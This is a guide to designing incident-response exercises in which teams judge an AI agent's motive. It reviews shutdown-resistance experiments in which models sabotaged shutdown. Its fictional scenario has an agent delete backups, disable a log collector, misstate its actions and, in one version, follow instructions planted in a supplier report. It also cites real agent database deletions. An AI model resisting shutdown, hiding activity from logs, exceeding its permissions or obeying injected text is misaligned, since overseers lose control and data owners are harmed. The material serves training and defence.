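Researchers already disagreed in 2025 about what an edited instruction can prove. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes experiments at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. The researchers gave models simple math problems and announced partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even after being told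 to allow the shutdown. Some people saw signs of a survival drive, which would be a goal of the model's own.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offered a more ordinary explanation. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't do both. DeepMind's researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. The model complied immediately in 7% of runs without advance warning, in 84% when the instructions told it to allow a shutdown, and in 100% when they said that the shutdown took priority over everything else. It still complied every time when also told that a newer model would replace it, a condition that ought to reveal a survival drive. The priority wording also worked on o3 and o4-mini. The researchers concluded that the test revealed "accident risk" more than a model pursuing its own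 agenda.

DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including a quick look at a file, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The final version set the priority and also told the model how to comply, because in some runs the model had done nothing, believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore can't be attributed to clearer priorities alone.

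Palisade replied that ambiguity didn't explain all of its results. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs despite an instruction to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Sabotage became more common when the researchers moved the instruction into the system prompt, where developers set rules that OpenAI trains its models to prioritize. Harder math problems made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the models saw the easy ones as a trick. A warning that the model would "never run again" increased resistance in every model tested, though Schlatter and colleagues thought the models probably recognized the warning as fiction.

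DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts and agreed that they worked less well than its own, but took this as more evidence that models are sensitive to wording. That argument is hard to refute, because any remaining resistance can be blamed on an unclear instruction. A commenter on DeepMind's post also objected that even if an instruction overrides a behavior, the model may still have had a reason for it. The model may see that staying on helps it finish the task but give explicit orders more weight.

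Most of this evidence fits an agent pursuing its assigned task, so the disagreement is largely about when misreading a task becomes recklessness. A model has a fair excuse if it has two conflicting orders and no priority between them, but very little room for misreading if it has read "even if you have not completed the task". A survival drive is the explanation with the least support. A reader of Palisade's post rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule that awarded points for shutting down, and the models then avoided shutdown in at most 1 of 100 runs. Adding a line much like the "never run again" warning raised that to at most 2.

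Later work has not settled the matter. TRT World (2025) reported that Grok 4 and o3 still resisted shutdown in updated experiments with clearer instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical review, notes that most of Palisade's results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* now describes current behavioral research as mostly "existence proofs", which show that a model can do something but reveal less about why it does it.

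### Which tests take minutes, hours or weeks

Responders can use only the results of tests that finish before they have to decide. The shorter times below are rough estimates that assume the team already has the logs, a copy of the model and working software.

| Time | What investigators can do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Read the actions and then the reasoning around the harm, check the model's stated reasons, ask a copy a few questions | The transcript and, for the questions, access to the same model |
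| Hours | Show results singly to fresh copies, ask the same question at many points, try one or two simple edits | The same, plus software for running many copies and someone to check the scoring |
| Weeks | Run edits with proper comparisons, build realistic scenarios, interpret activations, arrange an outside review | The developer's cooperation, and its direct access to the model for activations |

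Whether a test takes hours or weeks depends mostly on preparation. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week project that aimed only to reproduce Palisade's setup and check the result. A realistic new scenario takes longer, and *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that designers easily overlook conflicting instructions that produce the behavior by themselves. Anthropic needed about six weeks to get from its first account to its second, and AISI's full assessment came more than three months after the alert.

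A four-hour exercise set on the night of an incident can therefore include all the results in the first row, and perhaps one from the second if participants ask for it early. Participants should have to choose which tests to run, because a real team couldn't run them all at once. Results from the third row belong in a later session set weeks after the incident, when participants have already decided whether to withdraw the model.

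## Writing clues that leave more than one explanation open

Designers start with the possible explanations and write clues that keep competent people undecided until they have had to act. Investigators work in the opposite direction, from a clue to the explanation it favors. Like investigators, designers can use the likelihood ratio, in their case to estimate before anyone plays how far each inject should shift a careful reader's judgment.

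The method has six steps:

1. Choose two or three explanations that could all have led to the same harm.
2. Fix the hidden truth, or deliberately leave it open.
3. List the clues that each explanation would probably leave behind.
4. Estimate how probable each clue is under each explanation.
5. Select and order the clues so that no explanation wins before participants make their main decision.
6. Test the result on people who had no part in writing it.

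### Choosing the explanations and the hidden truth

The explanations should lead to different decisions, or participants will have little reason to care which is right. Deception and reckless task pursuit are a good pair for the storage company. Either could explain why an agent deleted backups after reading that the company needed them, but the case for withdrawing the model everywhere is much stronger if the agent was deceptive. Participants can still consider all five explanations, but the designers write clues mainly for two or three because each extra explanation requires another set of estimates.

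A fixed hidden truth lets the staff work out answers to questions nobody planned for. Some designers leave the cause open instead. In Synergetic Solutions' *The Edits Nobody Approved* (2026), a small web agency notices automated visitors on a client's site, suspects a rival agency and blocks them. Eleven minutes later the traffic is back, now from what look like home internet connections in several countries. Participants never learn who is behind it. The facilitator asks what the rival-agency theory was based on and how the agency could have tested it before blocking the visitors.

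An open ending keeps the debrief on how people reasoned, because nobody can claim to have guessed right. But some participants will feel cheated, and evaluators have no correct answer to compare estimates with. Designers still have to decide every fact about what happened and can leave only the cause open.

### Listing the clues

Writers of medical exams have produced this kind of material for years. In a script concordance test, a doctor reads an uncertain case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding, then rates from −2 to +2 how the finding affects that diagnosis. In *Script Concordance Tests*, Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) advise writers to start with an uncertain situation they recently faced, list the plausible hypotheses, and ask what information would have helped. In their experience, two writers work well together, while larger groups get stuck on wording and trivial details.

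For the storage case, two writers could go through each record (instructions, tool-call log, chain of thought, summaries, network logs) and note what it would contain under each explanation. They should also note what would be missing. A reckless agent has little reason to leave a step out of its change note, so a missing step is some evidence against recklessness.

The writers then estimate how often each clue would appear. It helps to ask for a count, such as "Of 100 reckless agents that deleted these backups, how many would have done this first?" The writers should answer separately before comparing. If one says 10 and the other says 70, they are probably imagining different agents, and they need to resolve that before the exercise so that participants don't have the same argument.

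### How far a clue should move the estimate

The updating rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probabilities of two explanations. Suppose that when the exercise starts, deception is one-quarter as probable as recklessness. The odds of deception are then 1 to 4, and its probability is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Participants then learn that the agent switched off the log collector, a program that copies the agent's activity records to a separate store. A deceptive agent might do this to hide the deletion, while a reckless one might do it because storing logs costs money and its task is to cut the bill. Later, participants find that the agent listed the switch-off in its own change note.

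| Clue | Probability under deception | Probability under recklessness | Ratio | New odds | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The agent switched off the log collector before the deletion | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| The agent listed the switch-off in its own change note | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 1 to 6 | 14% |

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such incidents, 200 would be deceptive and 800 reckless. The agent would switch off the collector in 120 of the deceptive cases and 240 of the reckless ones, so 120 of the 360 cases with a switch-off, or 33%, would be deceptive. It would then list the switch-off in 36 of those 120 deceptive cases and 216 of those 240 reckless ones, so 36 of the 252 cases where it is listed, or 14%, would be deceptive.

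The second row of estimates applies only to agents that had already switched off the collector. In any sequence of clues, the estimates for each clue should likewise be conditional on everything participants have already seen.

If the same change note didn't mention the switch-off, it would raise the estimate of deception instead. The probability of that omission is 0.7 under deception and 0.1 under recklessness, a ratio of 7. The odds of deception therefore rise from 1:2 to 7:2, and its probability from 33% to 78%. A designer can get two quite different exercises by changing one line. A team that never asks for the note stays at 33%, which the facilitator needs to know when judging its decision.

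With three or more explanations, designers multiply each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing the clue if that explanation were true, then scale the results to add up to 100%. Suppose deception starts at 15%, recklessness at 60% and a setup error at 25%, and the agent would have switched off the collector in only 10% of setup errors. After that clue, the probabilities are 31% for deception, 61% for recklessness and 8% for a setup error.

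### Choosing the order

The order of the clues doesn't change the final estimate, because the updates are multiplied, but participants make decisions before they have seen all the clues. If they read the change note first, they learn about the switch-off and the agent's openness about it together, so the estimate drops from 20% to 14% and never reaches 33%. A designer who wants participants to take deception seriously for half an hour has to release the collector's status first and the note later.

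The estimates should also fall near the threshold for a decision. With the losses assumed earlier, the storage company should withdraw the model whenever the probability of deception is above 10%. These two clues keep the estimate between 14% and 33%, so a careful team would withdraw the model at every stage, and the uncertainty wouldn't affect that choice. For the model that schedules operating rooms, the threshold was one in three, which is exactly the estimate after the first clue. Designers can make a decision harder by changing the stakes and keeping the same clues.

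A reasonable working limit is that no explanation should seem more than about 75% likely before the main decision. That figure is a judgment, and experienced investigators could probably work with a higher one.

The final estimate should also guide how often each explanation is the hidden truth. If the complete set of clues leaves a 14% probability of deception, deception should be the truth in about one of every seven exercises that use the set.

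### Four common faults

The most tempting mistake is to write a clue that reveals the agent's intent, usually a theatrical chain of thought. Suppose the agent writes, "They must never find out what I have done." If a deceptive agent would write that in 20% of runs and a reckless one in 0.1%, the deceptive agent is 200 times as likely to write it. If the odds of deception were 1 to 4 before the clue, the probability is now 98%, which leaves participants too little doubt for the exercise to work. The line isn't necessarily unrealistic, since real models sometimes write such things, as Gemini did while planning its sabotage. It can go in the last inject, after participants have made their decisions. Earlier, the agent could write, "Finish before the 3:00 sync restores the copies," which fits both an agent that only wants a lower bill and one that wants no backups left.

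Some clues fit every explanation equally well. For example, "The agent reported that the task was complete" is neutral if the agent would have reported this under every explanation. An exercise needs plenty of these clues to look real, but designers shouldn't count them when balancing the evidence between explanations. A neutral clue that sounds alarming can be valuable. "The agent used an administrator password" may alarm participants until someone asks whether the agent had any other password.

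A clue can also contradict the hidden truth. Suppose the truth is that the agent recklessly pursued a lower bill, but one log shows it deleting backups that it knew cost nothing to store. Someone who reasons well will conclude that it wasn't trying to save money. A clue that is impossible under an explanation reduces that explanation's probability to zero, and no later clue can raise it. Before the exercise, one of the writers should explain how each clue came about if the hidden truth is correct. False records can pass this check. For example, an engineer may wrongly report that the collector was off all week, as long as the designers know why the engineer thinks so.

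The hardest fault to notice is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the agent's closing summary repeats its change note, including the switch-off. A participant who treats the summary as a new clue with a ratio of 1/3 will lower their estimate from 14% to 5%, which is below the storage company's threshold, and keep the model running. But nearly every agent that listed the switch-off in the note would repeat it in the summary, so the summary's ratio is close to 1. Designers can include this repetition on purpose, as long as they don't count it twice themselves.

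Fournier and colleagues advise against test cases that unfold in stages, because the answers then depend on each other. They recommend a new case for each set of questions. But an incident exercise has to unfold in stages to resemble an incident, which makes participants harder to score.

### Testing the clues on pilot readers

Writers who know the hidden truth are poor judges of how obvious it is, so they need pilot readers who don't know it. Ideally, some of these readers have the same background as the participants, and at least one can read the logs properly. The readers go through the injects in order and, after each one, privately write down probabilities for all the explanations, adding up to 100%, and a sentence on what changed their minds.

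Pilot ratings can identify ambiguous material, as they did for a psychology questionnaire. Combs, Penn and colleagues (2007) designed *The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ)* to measure how readily people see hostility in unclear situations, such as passing a group of teenagers who start to laugh. They wrote 25 short stories and had 200 students rate each from 1 (accidental) to 7 (intentional), with 4 marked as uncertain. They chose the five stories with averages nearest 4, from 3.89 to 4.23, as the ambiguous ones.

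An average of 4 can mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the students were certain of an accident and half of malice. Combs and colleagues chose their stories using only the averages. Exercise designers should also look at the spread, because the two patterns need different revisions.

| Pilot readers' estimates of deception | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All between 35% and 60% | Each reader is unsure | Keep the clue |
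| Half near 5%, half near 95% | Readers are sure of opposite things, perhaps because they assume different facts | Compare their reasons and supply the missing fact |
| Nearly all above 90% | The clue gives the answer away | Weaken it or release it later |
| Nearly all the same as before the clue | The clue fits every explanation | Keep it only as background |

Designers can also calculate the ratio a reader gave a clue. Someone who goes from 20% to 50% after learning about the log collector has moved from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, a ratio of 4, when the designers intended 2. If most readers do this, they may not realize that storing logs costs money, and adding a bill that lists log storage should lower the ratio.

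Some disagreement among readers is useful. Fournier and colleagues report that questions on which experts partly disagree better separate experienced examinees from beginners, while questions with very wide disagreement mostly add noise. They recommend panels of 10 to 20 experts for their tests. A company preparing one exercise may find only five readers, so one person switching from 0% to 100% would move the average by 20 points. With a group that small, the readers' written reasons are more useful than the average.

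The readers also need to be outsiders. *Pain Management in Older Adults* describes a test whose scoring key was the spread of answers from 13 geriatricians. They answered the cases independently and had not helped to write, review or select them.

Designers can check single clues apart from the story by using a procedure from phishing research. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants judged whether each of 169 emails was real or fake and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Three additional emails checked their attention. Each participant saw the emails in a different random order and received no feedback, so the researchers could study each email by itself. Pilot readers could judge individual log extracts in the same way, though clues that make sense only in sequence would still need to be read as part of the full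 story.

### What designers can borrow from the NIST Phish Scale

The NIST Phish Scale is a tested instrument for rating in advance how hard it is for a person to recognize a deceptive email in a phishing exercise. Organizations that send staff fake phishing emails need this rating because a low click rate means little if the email was obviously fake.

In the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), a rater first counts the cues that might reveal the email as phishing, using a list of 23 kinds, such as spelling errors, disguised links and threats. Each instance counts separately, so five spelling errors are five cues.

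The rater then scores how well the email's story fits its recipients, which the scale calls premise alignment. The score rises if the email imitates a workplace process, is relevant to the recipients' work, matches current events, or makes people worry about what happens if they don't click. It falls if the recipients have already had training or warnings about such emails. The rater gives each of these five elements an even number from 0 to 8, adds the first four, subtracts the fifth, and then looks up the difficulty.

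| Number of cues | Weak fit (10 or below) | Medium fit (11–17) | Strong fit (18 or above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (1–8) | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some (9–14) | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many (15 or more) | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

For example, an email with seven cues and scores of 6, 6, 2 and 4 has a fit of 14 after subtracting 4 for training, which makes it very difficult to spot.

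The ratings predict behavior, but unevenly. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. The employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. In *Different Seas, Different Phishes*, Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues (2025) found a weaker pattern in more than 68,000 emails to 36 organizations. Click rates were 8%, 9%, 7% and 11% from the easiest of four levels to the hardest, though they rose steadily from 6.5% to 14.8% when the researchers gave every campaign equal weight regardless of size. The email's topic seemed to matter more than its difficulty, as people clicked on 12% of limited offers and 3% of warnings about a compromised account.

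The scale itself is unsuitable for rating ambiguity, because a clue can be hard to find but clear once someone finds it. A line on page 40 of a log that settles the agent's motive makes an exercise difficult, but the motive is no longer ambiguous once someone reads that line. More cues make a phishing email easier to spot, whereas twenty clues about an agent's motive can leave it as unclear as two if the clues support competing explanations equally.

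Designers can borrow the habit of rating the material and the audience separately. The same log extract may puzzle a lawyer and be obvious to a storage engineer, so its likelihood ratio depends partly on who reads it. The element for earlier warnings also has an equivalent, because a group that has followed the 2026 incidents will start from different odds than one that hasn't.

Designers can also borrow a check from researchers by having two people estimate the likelihood ratios independently and comparing the results. In the study by Braun and colleagues, two people used written criteria to rate the campaigns independently. Their agreement was a decent 0.65, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Two designers working without written criteria should expect to agree less.

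### Using AI to write injects

Few designers want to write thousands of log lines by hand. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) lists using language models to write injects as future work. It suggests that smaller models may suit teachers because they can run locally, without sending sensitive data to another company.

Härer (2026), in *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, used a language model cautiously in a ransomware exercise. ("SOC" stands for security operations center, the team that watches an organization's alerts.) The language model wrote only the descriptions of seven alerts. A structured file fixed every event, time, address and command, and the links between the evidence and the participants' tasks. A separate program then compared the finished exercise with the file. To test the program, Härer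 planted four errors: a task that referred to missing evidence, an event that came before its cause, a question without an answer, and a changed computer address. The program caught all four and raised no false alarm on the correct version.

It didn't check what the model's sentences meant, which is where an exercise about motive is most likely to go wrong. A description saying that the agent "disabled logging to avoid detection" can ruin the exercise by stating the motive, even if every time and address is right.

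Language models also often remove uncertainty from text. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarize medical documents or rewrite them for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time, and turned about two in five of the statements marked as uncertain into definite ones. "Possible pneumonia" might become "pneumonia". Telling the models to preserve uncertainty didn't fully solve the problem. These were fairly small or older models working on medical text, so the best current ones may do better with logs. But if a model changes "probably a test copy" to "a test copy", the agent in the exercise will seem honestly mistaken rather than reckless.

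Designers who use a model to help write clues should settle the facts and the likelihood ratios first, and write the few decisive lines themselves. The model can write the routine entries around them. It should receive the facts without the hidden truth, so that it can't hint at the answer. Someone then has to check the output for words that state a motive, such as "covertly" or "by mistake", and for hedges the model has dropped.

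A current AI model would be a cheap way to find contradictions before people see the draft, but it can't replace the pilot readers because it can't show whether the company's own lawyers will find the evidence ambiguous. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* tested four models, all now old, on 750 script concordance questions, which measure how well someone adjusts a judgment in light of new information. The best, GPT-4o, scored 63.6%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but fell short of senior doctors.

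### Invented numbers and blurred objectives

The probabilities are mostly invented. Nobody has counted, for example, how often deceptive agents list a switch-off in their change notes. A few measured frequencies exist, such as those from the UK institute's replays, but they come from particular models in hacking tests.

The estimates are still useful if the design doesn't depend on their exact values, and designers can test that. Suppose the ratio is between 1.5 and 3 for the log collector and between 1/4 and 1/2 for the change note. The final probability of deception is then between 9% and 27%. Throughout that range, deception remains possible but less likely than recklessness, so the AI's intent is still unclear. However, 9% is just under the storage company's threshold for withdrawing the model, so that decision may depend on which estimates are used. The evaluators therefore shouldn't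 mark either choice as wrong on this evidence.

Feedback from pilot readers can't make the invented numbers accurate. It shows how people interpret a clue, but everyone could be misjudging how real agents behave. The facilitator should therefore never present the estimates in the debrief as facts about AI, or mark down a participant for saying 30% when the designers had 14%.

The other common objection is that ambiguity makes the learning objective unclear, because nobody can say what the group learned if nobody can say what the right answer was. This is a fair criticism of an objective like "determine why the agent deleted the backups", which the available evidence may not allow anyone to meet. A better objective would be for the team, within 20 minutes of receiving the change note, to write down a probability for each of at least two explanations and name one record that could change its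 decision. An evaluator can check whether the team did this, whichever explanation is true.

Teachers already combine uncertain situations with definite objectives. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) describes open-ended exercises of about 90 minutes in which teams handle several incidents at once. The learning outcomes come from a standard US description of an incident responder's job, and the tasks include investigating suspicious connections and writing a report. In the hotel-booking scenario by Synergetic Solutions, evaluators use a scoring guide to check whether the team kept a current list of what it knew, what it suspected and what it didn't know. These examples show that an evaluator can still say what participants were supposed to do when the cause is unclear, but not that people learn more that way.

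The objection does apply when details unrelated to the objective are unclear. If participants are practicing judgments about motive, they shouldn't also have to guess who is in charge, which systems the company owns or whether time has passed in the scenario. Designers should state those details plainly and leave only the agent's motive uncertain.

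## A worked exercise from the first alert to the debrief

The exercise below sets the storage case at Tessel Freight, a fictional logistics company that told its maintenance agent to cut storage costs. Overnight, the agent deleted the backups of the company's truck-dispatch database and switched off a log collector. Five people can play the exercise in about two hours.

In a similar incident in April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misread task. The founder asked the agent to explain itself, and according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database in 9 seconds*, its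 reply made clear that it had skipped basic checks and acted on guesses, which sounds more like recklessness than a misreading.

### Roles and background

The participants play the incident lead, who makes the final decisions; the engineer responsible for the agent; the head of security; the operations manager; and the lawyer, who also writes to customers. A facilitator and an evaluator are enough to run the exercise. The evaluator also checks any improvised answer against the written facts. For larger exercises, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) assigns this checking to a separate "ground truth advisor".

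Participants first see the scenario on the day. They get a page that defines the five explanations and gives this background:

- Tessel rents the agent's model from an outside developer. The same model also plans truck routes and fills in customs forms.
- If Tessel withdraws the model, staff will have to do both jobs by hand, and many deliveries will be late.
- The directors think that leaving a deceptive model in use would be nine times as harmful as withdrawing a harmless one, so they want it withdrawn if the probability of deception is above 10%. If it is only reckless, they would keep it and have a person approve its actions.

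The briefing takes ten minutes. One ground rule from Synergetic Solutions is especially useful for the lawyer: decisions in the exercise set no precedent.

### The six injects

Each inject is a printed card. The minutes count from the start of the session, and the times on the cards are Tessel's.

*Minute 10. An automatic alert reaches the engineer.*

> At 7:40, the backup check failed. It found 0 of 31 backups of the dispatch database. The account "maintenance-agent" deleted them at 2:14. Operations set the agent's current task: "Cut monthly storage costs by 20%. You may delete duplicate and expired files." The agent is running and is scheduled to start its next job, the customs archive, at 8:15.

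The team has to decide whether to stop the agent before its next job. The team should stop it and copy the logs, whatever the cause. If nobody has stopped the agent by minute 20, the facilitator announces that a night supervisor has done so, so that the later cards stay consistent.

*Minute 22. The monitoring team phones the head of security.*

> "We've had no logs from the storage servers since 2:06. The maintenance agent's account switched off the log collector eight minutes before the backups disappeared."

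The team votes for the first time on whether to withdraw the model from route planning and customs.

*Minute 35. The engineer finds the agent's change note.*

> 2:41. Removed 31 expired backup files. Switched off the storage log collector, which cost $640 a month. Storage costs are now below target.

Two customers' contracts require prompt notice of any loss of backups. By minute 45, the lawyer has to write the notice, and the team has to decide what to say about the cause.

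*At minute 48, the engineer receives two pages of the agent's chain of thought.* The pages concern routine files, except for one passage on the second.

> 2:11. The folder has a hold note: "Keep until the March migration is signed off." It's November, so the hold has lapsed. These count as expired and are safe to remove.

The migration is late, and nobody has approved it. Some careful contractors would have checked and others wouldn't, so a setup error, a misread task and recklessness all remain possible. The team has to decide whether to let a read-only copy of the agent help work out what else is missing. If the team refuses, the model's developer questions a copy instead.

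*Minute 62. The copy answers a question about when and why it switched off the collector.*

> "I switched off the log collector at 2:31, after the cleanup had finished. Log storage was the next largest item on the bill."

The card adds that the storage platform recorded the switch-off at 2:06 and that the copy was working from a summary of the night. The copy's answer makes the switch-off look like an afterthought, but a model can misreport its own past without lying. Participants may have expected a confession like the one Fortune (2025) describes, in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes and, when questioned, admitted running unauthorized commands.

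By minute 80, the team has to make its main decision, which is whether to withdraw the model everywhere.

*Minute 85. The facilitator moves the clock to 17:30, and the developer sends the result of a rerun.*

> "We restarted ten copies of the agent in a sealed copy of your storage, using the summary it wrote at 1:58. We added one line to the task: 'Ask before deleting anything kept for recovery.' Six asked, and four deleted the backups without asking."

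The team has to decide whether to reverse its decision and which cause to enter in the company's records.

### How the probabilities move

The table applies the updating rule from the previous section. The second column lists each clue's probability under the five explanations, in the same order as the columns to its right.

| Clue | Probability of the clue | Setup error | Misread task | Reckless task pursuit | Deception | Outside hijack |
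|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | – | 25% | 25% | 24% | 6% | 20% |
| Collector switched off | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | 19.8% | 19.8% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 31.7% |
| Change note lists the switch-off | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 28.8% | 28.8% | 27.6% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| Agent reasons that the hold has lapsed | 0.3, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 23.2% | 23.2% | 44.5% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| Agent gives the wrong time | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 48.0% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
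| Four of ten copies ignore the added line | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 68.2% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

For the second row, multiplying each starting weight by the probability of the clue gives 7.5, 7.5, 7.2, 3.6 and 12, which add up to 37.8. Deception's share is 3.6 / 37.8, or 9.5%.

All the numbers are invented, but there are reasons for the last three rows of clue probabilities. A reckless agent would often interpret the hold note in a way that let it continue, while a hijacked one would more often mention the outsider's instructions. A deceptive agent has a motive to misstate the time, but an honest one may also misstate it because summaries lose details. If the cause was a setup error or a misreading, the added line should have corrected nearly every copy. A deceptive model would more likely have deleted the backups in almost every run, or in none if it suspected a test.

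The hidden truth is that the agent pursued its task recklessly. It had seen that the migration was still open but went ahead with deleting the backups because that would meet its target.

At the first vote, in minute 22, the estimated probability of deception is 9.5%, just below the threshold for withdrawing the model. At the main decision it is 10.7%, just above the threshold. The second figure would also be 9.5% if the team assumed that a deceptive agent gives the wrong time in 70% of cases instead of 80%. Because the margins are this narrow, the evaluator should note only whether the team acted on its own estimate. The rerun then lowers the probability to 6.1%. A team that withdrew the model can now bring it back with a person approving its actions, and has no reason to regret withdrawing it.

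### A second version with one sentence removed

In the second version, the change note leaves out the sentence about the collector. The other five cards stay the same, but the hidden truth is now that an outsider hijacked the agent by planting instructions in a storage report from one of Tessel's suppliers. The instructions told the agent to treat old holds as lapsed, switch off log collection and leave that step out of its note. At 1:58, the agent's program replaced the agent's long transcript with a summary in the agent's own words, so the instructions now look like the agent's plan.

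The probability of the omission is 1 minus the earlier figure, or 0.1 under each of the first three explanations, 0.7 under deception and 0.8 under a hijack. If the later estimates stay the same, the results are:

| After | Setup error or misread task | Reckless task pursuit | Deception | Outside hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change note | 10.5% | 5.0% | 17.6% | 66.9% |
| Chain of thought | 12.6% | 12.1% | 21.2% | 54.0% |
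| Agent's answer | 5.7% | 8.1% | 38.0% | 48.2% |
| Rerun | 4.1% | 14.9% | 27.9% | 53.1% |

Many participants will probably take the omission as proof that the agent is hiding something. The probability of deception does rise well above the threshold, so the team should withdraw the model. But a hijack is more probable than deception throughout, and an intruder could plant the same text for the replacement model, so the team also has to look for the intruder.

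The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) calls repetition under changed conditions like this "thematic variation". A group can play both versions in one day, because the second takes less time to explain. The Hoover Institution's *Facilitator Game Overview*, for a crisis game about two fictional countries, gives groups 50 minutes to respond to the first scenario and 30 for the second, and tells them that the second is unrelated to what they did in the first. Tessel's participants need the same warning, or they will assume that the agent is reckless in the second version too.

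### What the facilitator may answer

The facilitator may say what any record contains, but not why the agent acted. The designers try to make each prepared answer about equally likely under all five explanations.

| If a participant asks | The facilitator answers |
|---|---|
| Which files did the agent read? | A list has 4,112 names, including the migration plan and a supplier's storage report. It doesn't record what the agent made of them. |
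| What does the migration plan say? | The sign-off has slipped to January. |
| What does the supplier's report say? | The supplier overwrites it every morning. It will look for last night's copy and reply tomorrow. |
| What was in the 1:58 summary? | "Treat lapsed holds as expired. Pause log collection. Keep the change note short." |
| Did anyone else use the agent's password? | The collector gathered the sign-in records, so there are none after 2:06. Earlier ones look normal. |
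| What did copies do without the added line? (after the last inject) | Nine of ten deleted the backups. |

The last question is a good one, because four deletions in ten mean little without a comparison. The facilitator shouldn't volunteer the answer.

Hoover Institution facilitators read from a script so that every group has a similar experience, and they answer most questions with "use your best judgment" or "consult the materials provided". Those answers would be too strict here, since participants are supposed to ask for records. But the facilitator still follows the Hoover rules against commenting on decisions and giving extra time.

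A good team may ask for the change note at minute 25. It should get the note then, and the evaluator should record the time. As a fair reward for asking, the team will vote with the probability of deception at 4.6% instead of 9.5%.

### Recording beliefs before discussion

After each inject, participants spend a minute alone filling in a card with five percentages that add up to 100 and one record that could change their minds. They can't enter a zero, because no later clue could raise it. The facilitator collects the cards and reads out the estimates of deception from lowest to highest, without names. The discussion begins only after this, because if the head of security spoke first, the engineer might adjust a number before writing it down.

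Before each of the two votes on withdrawal, participants fill in a second card, again alone. This sequence of private work, discussion and private estimates comes from the IDEA method, which *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA for rare disease trialists* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains to doctors planning clinical trials. The primer phrases questions in terms of familiar cases, such as how many of 20 patients would respond. Tessel's card can ask, "Of 100 incidents that looked like this one, how many would have each cause?"

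Jiang and colleagues also recommend a practice question on an unrelated subject, such as tomorrow's temperature at noon. The briefing should include one so that people who have never put a number on a belief don't have to learn how during the first inject.

### When participants reject the scenario or wait for certainty

Someone will probably say that the story couldn't happen. For example, the engineer may object that the company's own agent has no permission to switch off a log collector. The facilitator can reply that Tessel's agent had that permission, ask the engineer to write down which control would have prevented the shutdown, and move on. After the exercise, somebody should check that the control exists. If a participant objects that software can't have motives, they can instead say which change to the agent's instructions would have saved the backups.

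A senior participant who wants to change the exercise is harder to handle. *Your boss, players and sponsor* (Downes-Martin, 2012) describes a retired three-star officer who redesigned a military game during play. The game's director didn't object, and the changes seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had commissioned the game. Downes-Martin advises directors to meet senior players early, use their good ideas while the design can still change, and get their agreement to play the game as written. If a senior player still tries to redesign it, the director should acknowledge the idea's merits and ask the player to return to the design. If that fails, the director should stop the game and call in the sponsor.

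Other participants will want to wait for one more record. Researchers who study emergency commanders call one form of this "decision inertia". *Group processes and interoperability*, a study of the UK's response to Covid-19, explains that commanders in this state go back and forth between the bad consequences of acting and of not acting. The facilitator can ask which record the team is waiting for, when it will arrive, and whether any plausible result would change the decision. If the discussion continues, the operations manager gets a prepared message: "Tonight's customs forms start in ten minutes. Do we use the model?" This adds pressure without hinting at the model's motive. The briefing should have explained that a team with no decision by minute 80 counts as having chosen to leave the model running.

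### Running a live version safely

In a live version, participants search realistic logs on computers instead of reading cards. This version seldom needs a live agent, because the designers have already written the agent's actions and its one answer, and leaving out a live agent removes the greatest danger.

If the exercise does include a working agent, the staff have to isolate it and test the isolation themselves. Anthropic thought its 2026 tests were cut off from the internet, and they weren't. A sensible minimum is:

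- Run the agent on separate machines with invented data, using passwords that work nowhere else.
- Block all outside connections, then try to reach the internet from the agent's own machine before play starts.
- Search for real companies with the fictional names, and use web addresses reserved for examples.
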